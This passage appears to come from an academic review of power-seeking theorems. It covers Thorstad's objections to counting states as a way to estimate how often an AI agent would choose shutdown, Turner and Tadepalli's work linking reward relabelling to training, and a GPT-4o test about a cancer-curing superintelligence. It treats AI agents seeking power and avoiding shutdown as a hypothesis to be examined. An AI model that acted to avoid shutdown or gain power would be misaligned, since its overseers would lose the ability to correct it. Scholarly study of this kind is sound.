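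Thorstad's second objection is to counting states to estimate how often an agent would choose shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up shut down or in one of three other states. If each state is equally likely to be the one it values most, it chooses shutdown a quarter of the time. Now replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", nine connected states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same count, it enters Dreamland nine times in twelve. Either developers have an easy way to make AI systems safe, or the count is wrong because a sensible agent would value all nine states about equally, in which case counting states was a poor guide to shutdown too.

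This is a serious problem for results that rely on relabelling, including Tarsney's Propositions 3 and 4. It doesn't affect results that rely on inclusion or interiority, because adding states inside Dreamland never makes the outcomes outside it available. However, real choices rarely meet the conditions for those results.

The third objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on relabelled versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of relabellings that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime.

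Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests an answer, because it ties relabelling to training. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever reward it gets. Suppose a better algorithm can explore four rooms, and a key in the first room carries a higher reward than a sword further on. The trained agent may take the key and stay. If the developers swap the two rewards, it leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods respond to more such changes. If so, relabelled goals are closer possibilities for an AI system than reversed values are for Thorstad, because a reward is much easier to change than an upbringing.

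However, this doesn't establish which rewards developers will choose. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, and so show at most that designers must use some judgement. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

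Thorstad thinks language models make this easier, because they already understand a good deal of morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that such a model doesn't interpret instructions in a mindlessly literal way, but its answer about an imagined case is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. Gallow thinks it will take careful empirical work to find out what desires, if any, future systems are likely to have.
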